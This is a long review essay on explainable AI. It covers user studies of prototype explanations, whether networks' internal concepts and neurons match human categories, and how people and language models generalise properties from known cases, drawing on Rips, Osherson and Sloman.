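Davoodi and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's output. The 96% accuracy for ProtoPNet is weak evidence that workers understood the network's comparisons with prototypes. Each of the ten matches came with a number for its species and a confidence score, so a worker could have got most answers right by finding the number that appeared most often near the top of the list, without looking at the birds. The researchers also left out every photograph for which the top ten matches were not enough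 to reproduce the network's output. The result does show that people can follow the final addition, which they could not do for ProtoPool, where a prototype can belong to several categories.

Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether people could catch errors. They recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, people saw a single output with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. Those shown ProtoPNet's matches accepted 73.2% of the correct outputs and 53.6% of the wrong ones, while those shown heatmaps accepted 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time with heatmaps, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, where guessing would give 25%. These figures cover only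 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. A different network produced each kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show which kind is better, but people accepted many wrong outputs with both ProtoPNet and heatmaps. In *EPIC*'s user study, people likewise agreed with the classifier when it was right and had trouble noticing when it was wrong.

Karolczak and Stefanowski expect prototypes to have the opposite effect. They think a prototype that clashes with the user's own idea of the category should interrupt quick acceptance and prompt closer thought. This may require users to already have a clear idea of the category, and few people know what distinguishes 200 species of bird. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the claimed mental benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in demanding real-world settings.

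The driving study by Vamshi and Yang is more favourable. Their agent steers a car round a simulated track, and they explain it by showing one typical situation for each action, such as braking. One group of 25 people saw these prototypes, while another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. In ten of them the track was normal and the car drove safely, and in the other ten there were new road types and red obstacles and the car failed. The groups gave similar ratings on the normal track. On the altered track, people who had seen the prototypes rated the car's safety more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it.

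This tests whether people can predict failures, which matters more than whether they like the explanations, but Vamshi and Yang report the ratings only as plots, without a significance test. Every failure happened on an unfamiliar track, so someone who had seen pictures of ordinary driving could notice that the new roads looked different and lower their rating without learning how the agent chooses its actions. That is still a useful warning, and it fits Karolczak and Stefanowski's suggestion that a case far from every prototype should make people suspicious. Vamshi and Yang's study doesn't show that prototypes would help with failures on the normal track. When people separately rated how well prototypes represented each action, they slightly preferred the ones chosen by humans for every action except acceleration.

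The benefit for professionals has been small so far. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with prototype explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates (p = .008), and then to 14.3 with the explanations (p = .6). Their confidence rose slightly but significantly when the explanations were added, but their trust in the model did not. Some clinicians got worse with explanations, and those who said the explanations had helped were generally the ones who improved. A study of ten people could easily miss a modest benefit. But the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its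 estimates, and the explanations did not significantly change how often they agreed with it.

### Tables and boundaries

A row of data, such as a loan application, is harder to take in than a photograph of a magpie because people have to read it column by column. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that showing a whole typical applicant would overwhelm people if there were hundreds of columns. They propose prototypical parts, which are small groups of features with a range of values for each. Their example is a "luxury property" with an area of at least 250 square metres, no more than two kilometres from the centre and built in 2020 or later.

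This would be easier to read than 500 columns. But a list of conditions that a house must meet is closer to a classical definition than to a typical example, so the argument from human categorisation supports showing a typical luxury flat more than showing this rule. Few networks for tabular data can learn such parts yet. The paper argues for building them but includes no user study.

Typical examples also don't show where the boundary between classes is. Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant who earns £34,000 and shows them a typical successful applicant who earns £60,000. The applicant can't tell whether £35,000 would have been enough or whether the program requires £55,000. Karolczak and Stefanowski agree that prototypes can't show this, and recommend combining them with feature attributions, which identify the features that matter, and counterfactuals, which locate the boundary.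 The prototypes show where real cases are common. They add that a typical case can be a safer goal than a counterfactual, because an applicant whose income is just above the boundary could fall below it after a small change, while one who resembles the typical successful applicant has a margin. However, the applicant may do far more than necessary to reach that goal.

### Which examples teach a category

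A program could also show how much the members of a category vary by choosing less typical examples, as people do when they teach. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults three invented species. The members of each species varied gradually from one creature to a quite different one, with the most typical member in the middle. The adults chose one, two or three members to teach a trainee about the species.

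When participants could choose only one example, they picked the middle creature most often (26% of the time), followed by the creatures at either end (12.5% each). The most popular pair was the two ends, and the most popular set of three was the two ends and the middle. When they chose two or three examples, these were much further apart than randomly selected ones would be.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several rules, using two image networks to measure similarity. One rule picks the members that are most similar to all the others on average. With three choices it picks near-duplicates: on a scale from 0 to 1, one network's choices were at 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55. This rule matched people badly. A second rule picks a set that represents the whole species well:

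representativeness = sum, over all members, of the similarity to the nearest chosen example

A third rule maximises the distances between the chosen examples, and a fourth adds representativeness and distance. With the better of the two networks, this fourth rule came closest to people's choices of two examples. For three examples, every rule except the first did about equally well.

Representativeness alone doesn't explain the popular pair. Suppose members are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and similarity falls in proportion to distance. The most representative pair is then at 0.25 and 0.75, where members are on average 0.125 from the nearest example. With examples at 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, the same as with the middle creature alone. People who choose the ends show the full range, but their examples are less close to the typical members. This makes sense if the trainee will assume that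 anything between the two examples also belongs.

A program that shows its few most typical cases therefore does what these teachers avoided. This may not apply to nearest neighbours, which answer a question about one photograph and don't try to teach the whole category. The experiment also recorded only which examples teachers chose, and didn't test whether anyone could learn the species from them. Nor did the task ask for help in telling one species from another, which a person needs when a program has to decide between a magpie and a crow.

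## Whether a machine's internal concepts match human categories

The explanation that a network chose the label "magpie" because of the bird's white belly is faithful only if something inside the network responds to white bellies, or to something close to them, and affects the label. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards the network for correct labels whatever features it uses. Researchers can test for a match by comparing which things people and networks treat as similar. They can also look for a part of the network that responds to a concept, then change that part and see whether the output changes.

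### Odd one out

In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the other two. A network produces a list of numbers for each picture, and researchers use these lists to calculate how similar each pair is. The picture left out of the most similar pair counts as the network's choice.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) collected such choices from 473 people. Some sets of pictures came from broadly different categories, some came from a single category, and some tested whether people noticed a boundary between categories. The researchers compared people's majority choices with the choices of several vision networks, before and after training the networks to be more like people. Guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the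 time.

| Pictures | Networks before | Networks after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Most of the networks already detected category boundaries about as well as people did, which is close to what training on labels rewards. They did much worse on broad relations, and the weakest network did hardly better than chance. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed them near other animals.

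The extra training began with people's choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the numbers from one large vision model, the "teacher", until its similarities predicted these choices and how uncertain people were about them. The teacher then judged many sets of ordinary photographs, and the other networks learned to reproduce its similarities. Most of the "human" judgements in the training therefore came from a model of human judgement. After training, the networks tended to be more uncertain about the sets that took people longer to answer, although nobody had directly trained them to do this. For broad categories, the correlations between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.5.

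People and networks can agree on the odd one out while using different features. Given a lizard, a frog and a banana, a person might reject the banana because it isn't an animal, and a network might reject it because it is yellow. The odd-one-out test is therefore better at casting doubt on an explanation than at confirming one. If a network groups lizards with plants, "because it is an animal" probably doesn't describe how the network reached its answer.

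### Typicality in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human category ratings from the 1970s, including Rosch's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored how well the two groupings matched, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings at the models' input and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an old model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so size wasn't what mattered most.

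The models matched people much less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close items were to their category names in the models' representations, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were worse at reflecting typicality than the input embeddings.

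Despite this result, a language model might represent typicality in some way other than distance from the category's name, and might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The method also needs access to embeddings, so Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They also conclude that the models organise items more efficiently than people do, by a score that adds two costs:

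score = bits needed to name an item's cluster + β × average squared distance from the cluster's centre

For example, eight items in two clusters of four need one bit. β sets how much the distance counts in the score. The models' clusters all had lower (better) scores than the human categories, but the algorithm that made the clusters minimises the same squared distance, which put the human categories at a disadvantage. The typicality result is better evidence of a difference between models and people.

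### Finding a concept inside a network

A more direct method is to show a network pictures that people have labelled with concepts such as "bed" or "dog", and find which of its units respond to each concept. Some methods look for a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number, and others for a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons.

The labels these methods assign depend a great deal on which pictures are used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons of one scene classifier using two sets of pictures, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. The directions found for 32 concepts also differed between the two sets, with an average similarity of only 0.08, where 1 would mean that they were the same.

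Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how easily networks learn the concepts used in explanations. One method explained the label "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the classifier detects toilets and then infers a bathroom. It may recognise the whole room in some other way and tend to be right when there is a toilet.

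To find out, researchers have to change the unit and watch the output. Much of this work is now on language models, where opinion about single neurons has changed. In 2023 Anthropic argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the neurons' activity into features that might each have one meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then found that descriptions of a model's computation could be as sparse when they used neurons as when they used such features.

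In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with a different job on each side could count as two successes. Cammarata also retrained an old image network with a better architecture, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. A network's concepts may therefore be broader or narrower than the basic-level categories that its users prefer.

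The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata accepts. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no ordinary word covers the result. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by a team that includes Cammarata, cites Murphy and Medin on this difficulty and tries to address it by studying what a neuron does in the network as well as which texts activate it.

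AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A second model, given the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since "animals" would often pass as a description of a neuron for dogs. A harder test was to switch the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put back the activity that the description predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons contribute to the output.

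In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what neurons add to the output, and switched neurons off to check. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron seems to mix two concepts, but its output is the same in both cases. In *Part 2*, they steered models' behaviour with selected neurons about as well as trained methods did, which is further evidence that the neurons have the expected effects. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an explanation that names one neuron would leave out most of the cause.

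The case that directions match human categories is weaker. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one behaviour when applied alone, but an unrelated third behaviour when applied together. These directions may be unusual, because Hewitt searched for ones with these properties, but they show that a direction can have the effect its label describes at one strength and a quite different effect at another.

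### How many concepts a reader can use

Even if every part of a network had a good description, people could read only a few of the descriptions. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups saw explanations that assigned points to 8, 16 or 32 concepts in a photograph, such as 4.2 for a bed and minus 1.5 for a coffee table. They marked the concepts they could see, and the points for those concepts were added to give a total for each of four scenes. Accuracy for these three groups is calculated as if people chose the scene with the highest total. The fourth group instead saw ten example pictures for each scene.

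| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people noticed | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not asked | 60.0% |

More concepts took people more time and didn't improve their predictions. When people chose how many concepts they wanted, knowing that longer explanations matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats 32 as a strict limit and 8 as best for accuracy. The data support only a weaker conclusion, that 8 concepts did as well as 32 in much less time. Nobody tested predictions with more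 than 32 concepts, and the difference between 8 and 32 was about one percentage point, in groups whose members varied by more than 20.

A short explanation can be at least as faithful as a long one. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested methods that find concepts automatically, and several barely improved or got worse as they found more concepts. But a short explanation leaves out most of the computation. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied with little harm to the model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that this still left 320 neurons in each layer for each piece of text. In a test of 23 models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the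 smallest.

### Fitting the machine to people, or people to the machine

Designers can try to change a network whose concepts differ from people's, and results from Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this need not make it perform worse. When networks had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, the more human-like versions did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They were also more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs that networks tend to misclassify. But Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable, because human judgements contain mistakes and may differ between cultures.

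A stricter method, the concept bottleneck model, first scores the photograph on concepts that people can name, such as "white belly" or "long tail", and then calculates the label from these scores alone. The concepts are therefore part of the calculation, as the matches are in ProtoPNet. In early versions, people had to label every concept by hand, and limiting the model to those concepts made it considerably less accurate.

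Newer versions recover the accuracy partly by misusing the concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, found that several kinds of bottleneck model label images well while relying on concepts that are not in the picture. The "striped wing" score, for example, might encode some other clue about the species. Common measures can hide this. If 5 of 100 concepts are present, a model that reports none of them is still 95% accurate. Panousis and Marcos prefer to measure what share of the concepts a model uses are actually present. This is a better check, but it doesn't prove faithfulness, because the bird may have a white belly while the "white belly" score responds to the lawn.

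In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should be given new words for a machine's concepts rather than reuse old ones, because an old word encourages them to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. Their best example is chess, where earlier researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The researchers would have had nothing new to teach if designers had limited AlphaZero to concepts that players already had.

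Hewitt and colleagues reject the objection that a long description in ordinary words would work as well as a single word for a concept. They argue that people can hardly reason with a concept if they have to describe it in full each time, as they would if they had no word for "house". They also disagree that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They expect the opposite once machines surpass people, because people will then lack the concepts behind the machines' success.

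In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained it on pairs of better and worse responses until using the word in a request made the better kind more likely. One such word made the model Gemma vary its answers. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, and had about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. Adding the new word to the request raised that chance sharply.

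Hewitt and colleagues use that word to teach a human concept to a machine. Only one of their experiments goes the other way, with a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses that were meant to be extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to those meant to be extremely bad. To find out what the word meant, the researchers read the responses and described them in ordinary English. The good ones were effusive, and the bad ones were often refusals. This finding is useful, but the difference in scores is small, and understanding it didn't require a new concept. The researchers also acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it.

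Changing a network to use human concepts can lose knowledge that people don't have, and the concepts may not mean what their familiar labels suggest. Inventing new words for the network's own concepts avoids both problems, but people have to learn the words before an explanation makes sense. That effort is worthwhile for a chess grandmaster, but a loan applicant who will see only one explanation is better served by a model built on familiar concepts, provided someone has checked that the model uses them as people do.

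## Which generalisations from known cases people accept

An explanation usually covers a single output, so the reader still has to work out what the program will do with other inputs. For half a century, psychologists have studied how people generalise from known cases to new ones, mostly by telling them a fact about one kind of animal and asking which other kinds it applies to.

In *Properties of inductive reasoning*, Heit (2000) traces the research back to *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (Rips, 1975), which reports three experiments with 404 undergraduates. The students imagined a small island where every member of one species, such as rabbits, had a new contagious disease. They then estimated what proportion of another species, such as dogs, would have it too. Rips could compare these estimates with a map that placed similar species close together. A species counted as typical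 if it was near the point on the map for its whole category, such as mammals.

Students extended the disease further when the known case (the premise) was more similar to the new one (the conclusion). When rabbits had the disease, for example, students gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears. They also extended it further when the premise was more typical, so a disease of bluejays led to higher estimates for other birds than a disease of geese did. Both effects remained when Rips separated them statistically. The typicality of the conclusion made no difference. Other things being equal, students were as willing to extend a disease to geese as to bluejays.

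Rips's explanation was that when people know little about a property, they assume it is distributed like the properties they know better. Bluejays share more known properties with other birds than geese do, so a new fact about bluejays is more likely to hold for other birds. This assumption is sensible as long as the new property isn't unusual.

The finding that conclusion typicality has no effect is less certain. In a later paper, *Category-based Induction*, Hampton found that people do extend properties more willingly to typical members of a category, and ruled out familiarity as the explanation.

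### What 80 students chose

In an earlier paper also titled *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) moved from single species to arguments with several premises and to conclusions about whole categories. They used "blank" properties, such as having an ulnar artery, that people know too little about to have an opinion on which animals have them. If the property were "can outrun a lion", people would think about legs and speed, but with an ulnar artery they have only the animals' names to go on.

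The researchers showed 80 students pairs of arguments and asked them to choose the stronger one in each pair. Four of the results became especially well known:

| Argument most students chose | Alternative | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do | 73 to 7 |
| Hippos and hamsters have it, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have it, so all mammals do | 59 to 21 |
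| Crows and peacocks have it, so all birds do | Crows, peacocks and rabbits have it, so all birds do | 68 to 12 |
| Robins have it, so all birds do | Robins have it, so ostriches do | 52 to 28 |

The first result is Rips's premise typicality effect, but with a whole category as the conclusion. The second shows that people prefer diverse evidence.

The third result is surprising because extra premises usually make an argument more convincing. People find "all birds" better supported by sparrows, eagles and hawks than by sparrows and eagles alone, which psychologists call monotonicity. Adding rabbits to the crows and peacocks had the opposite effect, called non-monotonicity, although it took no evidence away. The fourth result, the inclusion fallacy, is a mistake by the ordinary rules of probability because ostriches are birds.

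### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues explained all four results with one formula:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how much the conclusion category resembles the premise category closest to it. Coverage is based on the smallest familiar category that contains all the premises and the conclusion. It is each member's similarity to its closest premise, averaged over all the members of that category. The weight α, which is between 0 and 1, is the only adjustable number in the model, as *A Relevance Theory of Induction* points out, so researchers have little room to adjust the predictions once they have measured how similar the categories are.

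When the conclusion is a whole category, the similarity term is also an average over its members. If all the premises belong to that category, the two terms are equal, so the strength of the argument is its coverage.

Suppose that hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice are the only mammals. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the other animal of its size and 0.2 to the remaining two. If the premises are about hippos and rhinos, the four animals score 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so coverage is 0.6. If they are about hippos and hamsters, the scores are 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.9, so coverage is 0.95. Adding rhinos to hippos barely raises coverage, because the two are so similar. Adding hamsters raises it much more, because the scores for both hamsters and mice go up.

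Coverage is a sum divided by the number of members. Qiu and colleagues used the same sum to measure how well a set of teaching examples represents a species. As with those examples, the most different pair doesn't always give the best coverage.

The other results follow similarly. Robins resemble more birds than penguins do, so they cover the category better. An extra premise from the same category can raise the members' scores but never lower them, which gives monotonicity. But rabbits aren't birds, so adding them widens the smallest category containing everything in the argument to "animal". Suppose crows and peacocks cover birds at 0.7, while crows, peacocks and rabbits cover animals, including fish and insects, at only 0.4. The similarity term stays at about 0.7, because few birds are more similar to a rabbit than to a crow or a peacock. With α = 0.5, the argument's strength falls from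 0.7 to 0.55.

For the inclusion fallacy, suppose there are five kinds of bird, with these similarities to robins:

| Robin | Sparrow | Crow | Goose | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average, 0.62, is the strength of the argument from robins to all birds. The argument from robins to ostriches has the same coverage, but its similarity term is 0.1. With α = 0.5, its strength is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.36. The general argument is stronger for any α above 0.

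### Whether the inclusion fallacy is a mistake

If all birds have an ulnar artery, then ostriches have one, but ostriches could have one even if some other bird doesn't. So the claim about all birds can't be more probable than the claim about ostriches, whatever people have learned about robins. The similarity-coverage model breaks this rule because it uses an average, which can be higher than one of the numbers that go into it.

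Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto (2025), in *Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy*, defend the students by arguing that people who want to understand birds aim for beliefs that are informative as well as true. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would do best to believe nothing but tautologies. "All birds have an ulnar artery" is less probable than the claim about ostriches, but it contains much more information if it is true or nearly true. It can therefore be the better guess for someone trying to get close to the whole truth. Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness.

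This is a good defence of making bold guesses, but the students had to compare arguments, which may not have meant choosing a guess. In a later version of the task, participants had to judge which argument's facts "provide a better reason for believing the claim". That could mean either which claim is now more probable or which claim's probability the facts raised more.

The answers can differ. Suppose that robins and ostriches are the only birds, and that someone initially gives a 10% chance that both have the artery, 20% that only robins do, 10% that only ostriches do and 60% that neither does. When they learn that robins have it, only the first two possibilities remain, so the chance that both have it rises to one in three. The chance that ostriches have it is also one in three, but it started at 20%, while the chance that all birds have it started at 10%. The fact about robins therefore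 raised the probability of the general claim more, even though the two claims are now equally probable.

Students who read the question in the second way could reasonably have chosen "all birds". But some who chose it were probably making a mistake, because people make a similar one even when the question is explicitly about probability. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

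### Categories or features

The similarity-coverage model assumes that people know which categories contain which others, since they have to find the smallest one that includes everything in the argument. Steven Sloman's feature-based model does without this knowledge. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, present it as a connectionist model, a simple kind of neural network. Each premise links the features of one category to the new property, and the argument is strong if the conclusion category has many of the linked features. In its simplest form:

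strength = (features of the conclusion category that at least one premise category has) ÷ (all features of the conclusion category)

Suppose people think of birds in general as having ten features and of ostriches as having twelve, and that robins have nine of the bird features and six of the ostrich features. The argument from robins to all birds then has a strength of 0.9, and the one from robins to ostriches has a strength of 0.5. This gives the inclusion fallacy without averaging over species, because "bird" is just another list of features. Feature overlap also explains the diversity effect. Hippos and rhinos have largely the same features, so adding a premise about rhinos to one about hippos creates few new links, while adding one about hamsters brings in more of the features that mammals have.

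This model can't explain why 68 of the 80 students thought the extra premise about rabbits weakened the argument, because in the model an extra premise can add linked features but never remove any.

Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a property more readily from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds. If people reasoned only from category membership, they would treat both inferences as equally certain. The feature-based model predicts the difference, because robins share more features with birds in general than penguins do.

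Experiments with children suggest that categories matter too. Heit describes a study by Gelman and Markman in which children as young as four heard about unfamiliar internal properties of animals. The children tended to extend these properties between animals of the same category, such as a blackbird and a flamingo, even when another pair, such as a blackbird and a bat, looked more alike. Two-year-olds did something similar in a simpler task when the animals shared a label such as "bird", but not when they were described as "wet". A feature-based model could explain these results if children assume that birds have the same insides, but the children would then be using the category label to decide which features to assume. Other experiments have found that appearance also affects how children and adults generalise.

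People may use both kinds of information, and they may disagree about which category is typical. Carey found that children aged six and under readily extended a property from people to dogs and bees, but much less readily from dogs to people. Heit points out that this fits Rips's typicality effect if young children think of humans as very typical animals.

### Which findings are secure

Heit's review covers 25 years of experiments and lists eight results that any theory should explain. Three concern arguments with a single premise: the effects of similarity, premise typicality and the homogeneity of the conclusion category. The evidence for the homogeneity effect comes from a study by Nisbett and colleagues, which asked people to generalise from samples found on a remote island. When one sample of an invented substance called floridium conducted electricity, people expected most or all floridium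 to do so. But when one member of an invented tribe was obese, they were reluctant to conclude much about the others. Coverage can explain part of this, since one member of a uniform category resembles all the rest.

Two more results are that arguments are stronger when they have more premises and when their premises are more diverse. Heit adds that the evidence for diversity is mixed in children, and that too much diversity may not help even adults. *Relations between premise similarity and inductive strength* also describes diversity as a principle that other knowledge can override. The last three results concern the property. People extend some properties much further than others, and the property can change which categories they consider similar. Neither model accounts for this while it uses the same measure of similarity for every property.

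A larger experiment casts more doubt on the diversity effect. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 of Osherson's effects on 110 people recruited online, using mammals, birds and vehicles. Each person judged 66 of the 792 pairs of arguments. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The table shows how many of the three domains had a significant preference in the predicted direction.

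| Effect | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 |
| Premise typicality | 3 | 3 |
| Narrower conclusion is stronger | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, conclusion about a whole category | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, conclusion about one kind | 1 | 3 |
| Diversity, whole category | 0 | 2 |
| Diversity, one kind | 0 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, whole category | 3 | 2 |
| Non-monotonicity, one kind | 2 | 0 |
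| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 |

The effects of similarity and premise typicality appeared in every domain, but people showed no preference for diverse premises in any of them. In two cases they significantly preferred the less diverse ones. Han and colleagues generated thousands of candidate pairs and kept those for which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest differences, which should have made a diversity effect easier to find. They also made sure that the more diverse set didn't contain a more typical animal, whereas in Osherson's pair people may have chosen the set with hamsters over the one with rhinos partly because hamsters are more typical.

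Han and colleagues suggest that mixing mammals, birds and vehicles made the differences within any one pair seem small. Another possible reason is that participants were answering a long series of questions quickly. Whatever the reason, a designer shouldn't count on people noticing that one set of examples is more varied than another.

The inclusion fallacy appeared only for vehicles, so it is also less dependable than the 52 to 28 vote suggests. Asymmetry means that an argument from a typical animal to an untypical one, such as from mice to bats, seems stronger than the reverse. People showed this asymmetry only for birds. This isn't surprising if Hampton is right that typical conclusions also make an argument seem stronger, because the mice-to-bats argument has the more typical premise but the bats-to-mice argument has the more typical conclusion, and these advantages would partly cancel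 out.

The similarity-coverage model did better at ranking arguments by strength. In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the model used people's own similarity ratings, it predicted these scores best overall of the models tested. However, scores for arguments with conclusions about whole categories varied so much that differences between models mean little for those with two premises.

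### Whether language models judge as people do

When a language model explains something by analogy with known cases, users will find the explanation odd if they disagree with it about what those cases support. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's judgements about similarity and typicality matched people's. It also gave the expected reason, that robins are more representative of the typical bird. This helps with a question that Shani and colleagues left open, because it shows that a model can use typicality in its answers even if its internal word representations match people's typicality ratings poorly.

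Non-monotonicity was the main exception. People think bees are more likely to have a property when told that flies have it than when told that both flies and orangutans have it. They seem to consider why someone would mention orangutans at all. GPT-4 preferred the argument with the extra example in all three domains, often on the grounds that more examples make a conclusion stronger. GPT-4 also didn't commit the inclusion fallacy, and for birds it significantly preferred the narrower conclusion, which is correct by the rules of probability.

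GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since examined more closely what language models' judgements depend on. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) returned to Sloman's example of birds and penguins in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four small open models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?", where "daxable" is an invented word. Half of the 4,032 pairs were a category and one of its members. The other half had no such relation, but some were pairs of similar things, such as birds and bees.

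The models gave the right answer for between 79% and 90% of the pairs, so they clearly took account of category membership. But their tendency to say yes also rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured by people's odd-one-out choices. The models were therefore less sure about untypical members, as Sloman's participants were. Both were mistaken, since a fact about all birds applies to penguins too. Category membership and similarity were also entangled in the parts of the models' internal activity responsible for these answers.

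How readily people generalise depends on wording as well as content. Children from the age of four extend a property to a new bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less readily after "bears" and least after "some bears". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated this experiment with models that take both pictures and text. They first tested whether ten models could recognise the animals and understand "all" and "some". The two that did both reliably then showed the same order as the children. Internally, these models grouped "every bear" with "all bears", which suggests that they were responding to meaning and not just to the words used.

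Nobody explicitly teaches language models these habits, so *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) investigated where they come from. The researchers invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree of two groups, each divided into two pairs. Creatures in the same group shared some properties, and those in the same pair shared more. The researchers then trained several models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these properties. The text never named the groups.

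One creature also had an extra property that the training text never mentioned for its partner. The researchers measured how probable the models thought it was that the partner had this property, and compared this with properties of creatures outside the pair:

advantage = log P(property of its partner) − average log P(properties of creatures outside the pair)

The advantage became positive during training, so the models extended the new property mostly within the pair. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the advantage disappeared. The models had grouped the creatures by their known properties and then extended the new property within the same groups. This is very close to what Rips thought the students were doing, and it requires only training to predict the next word.

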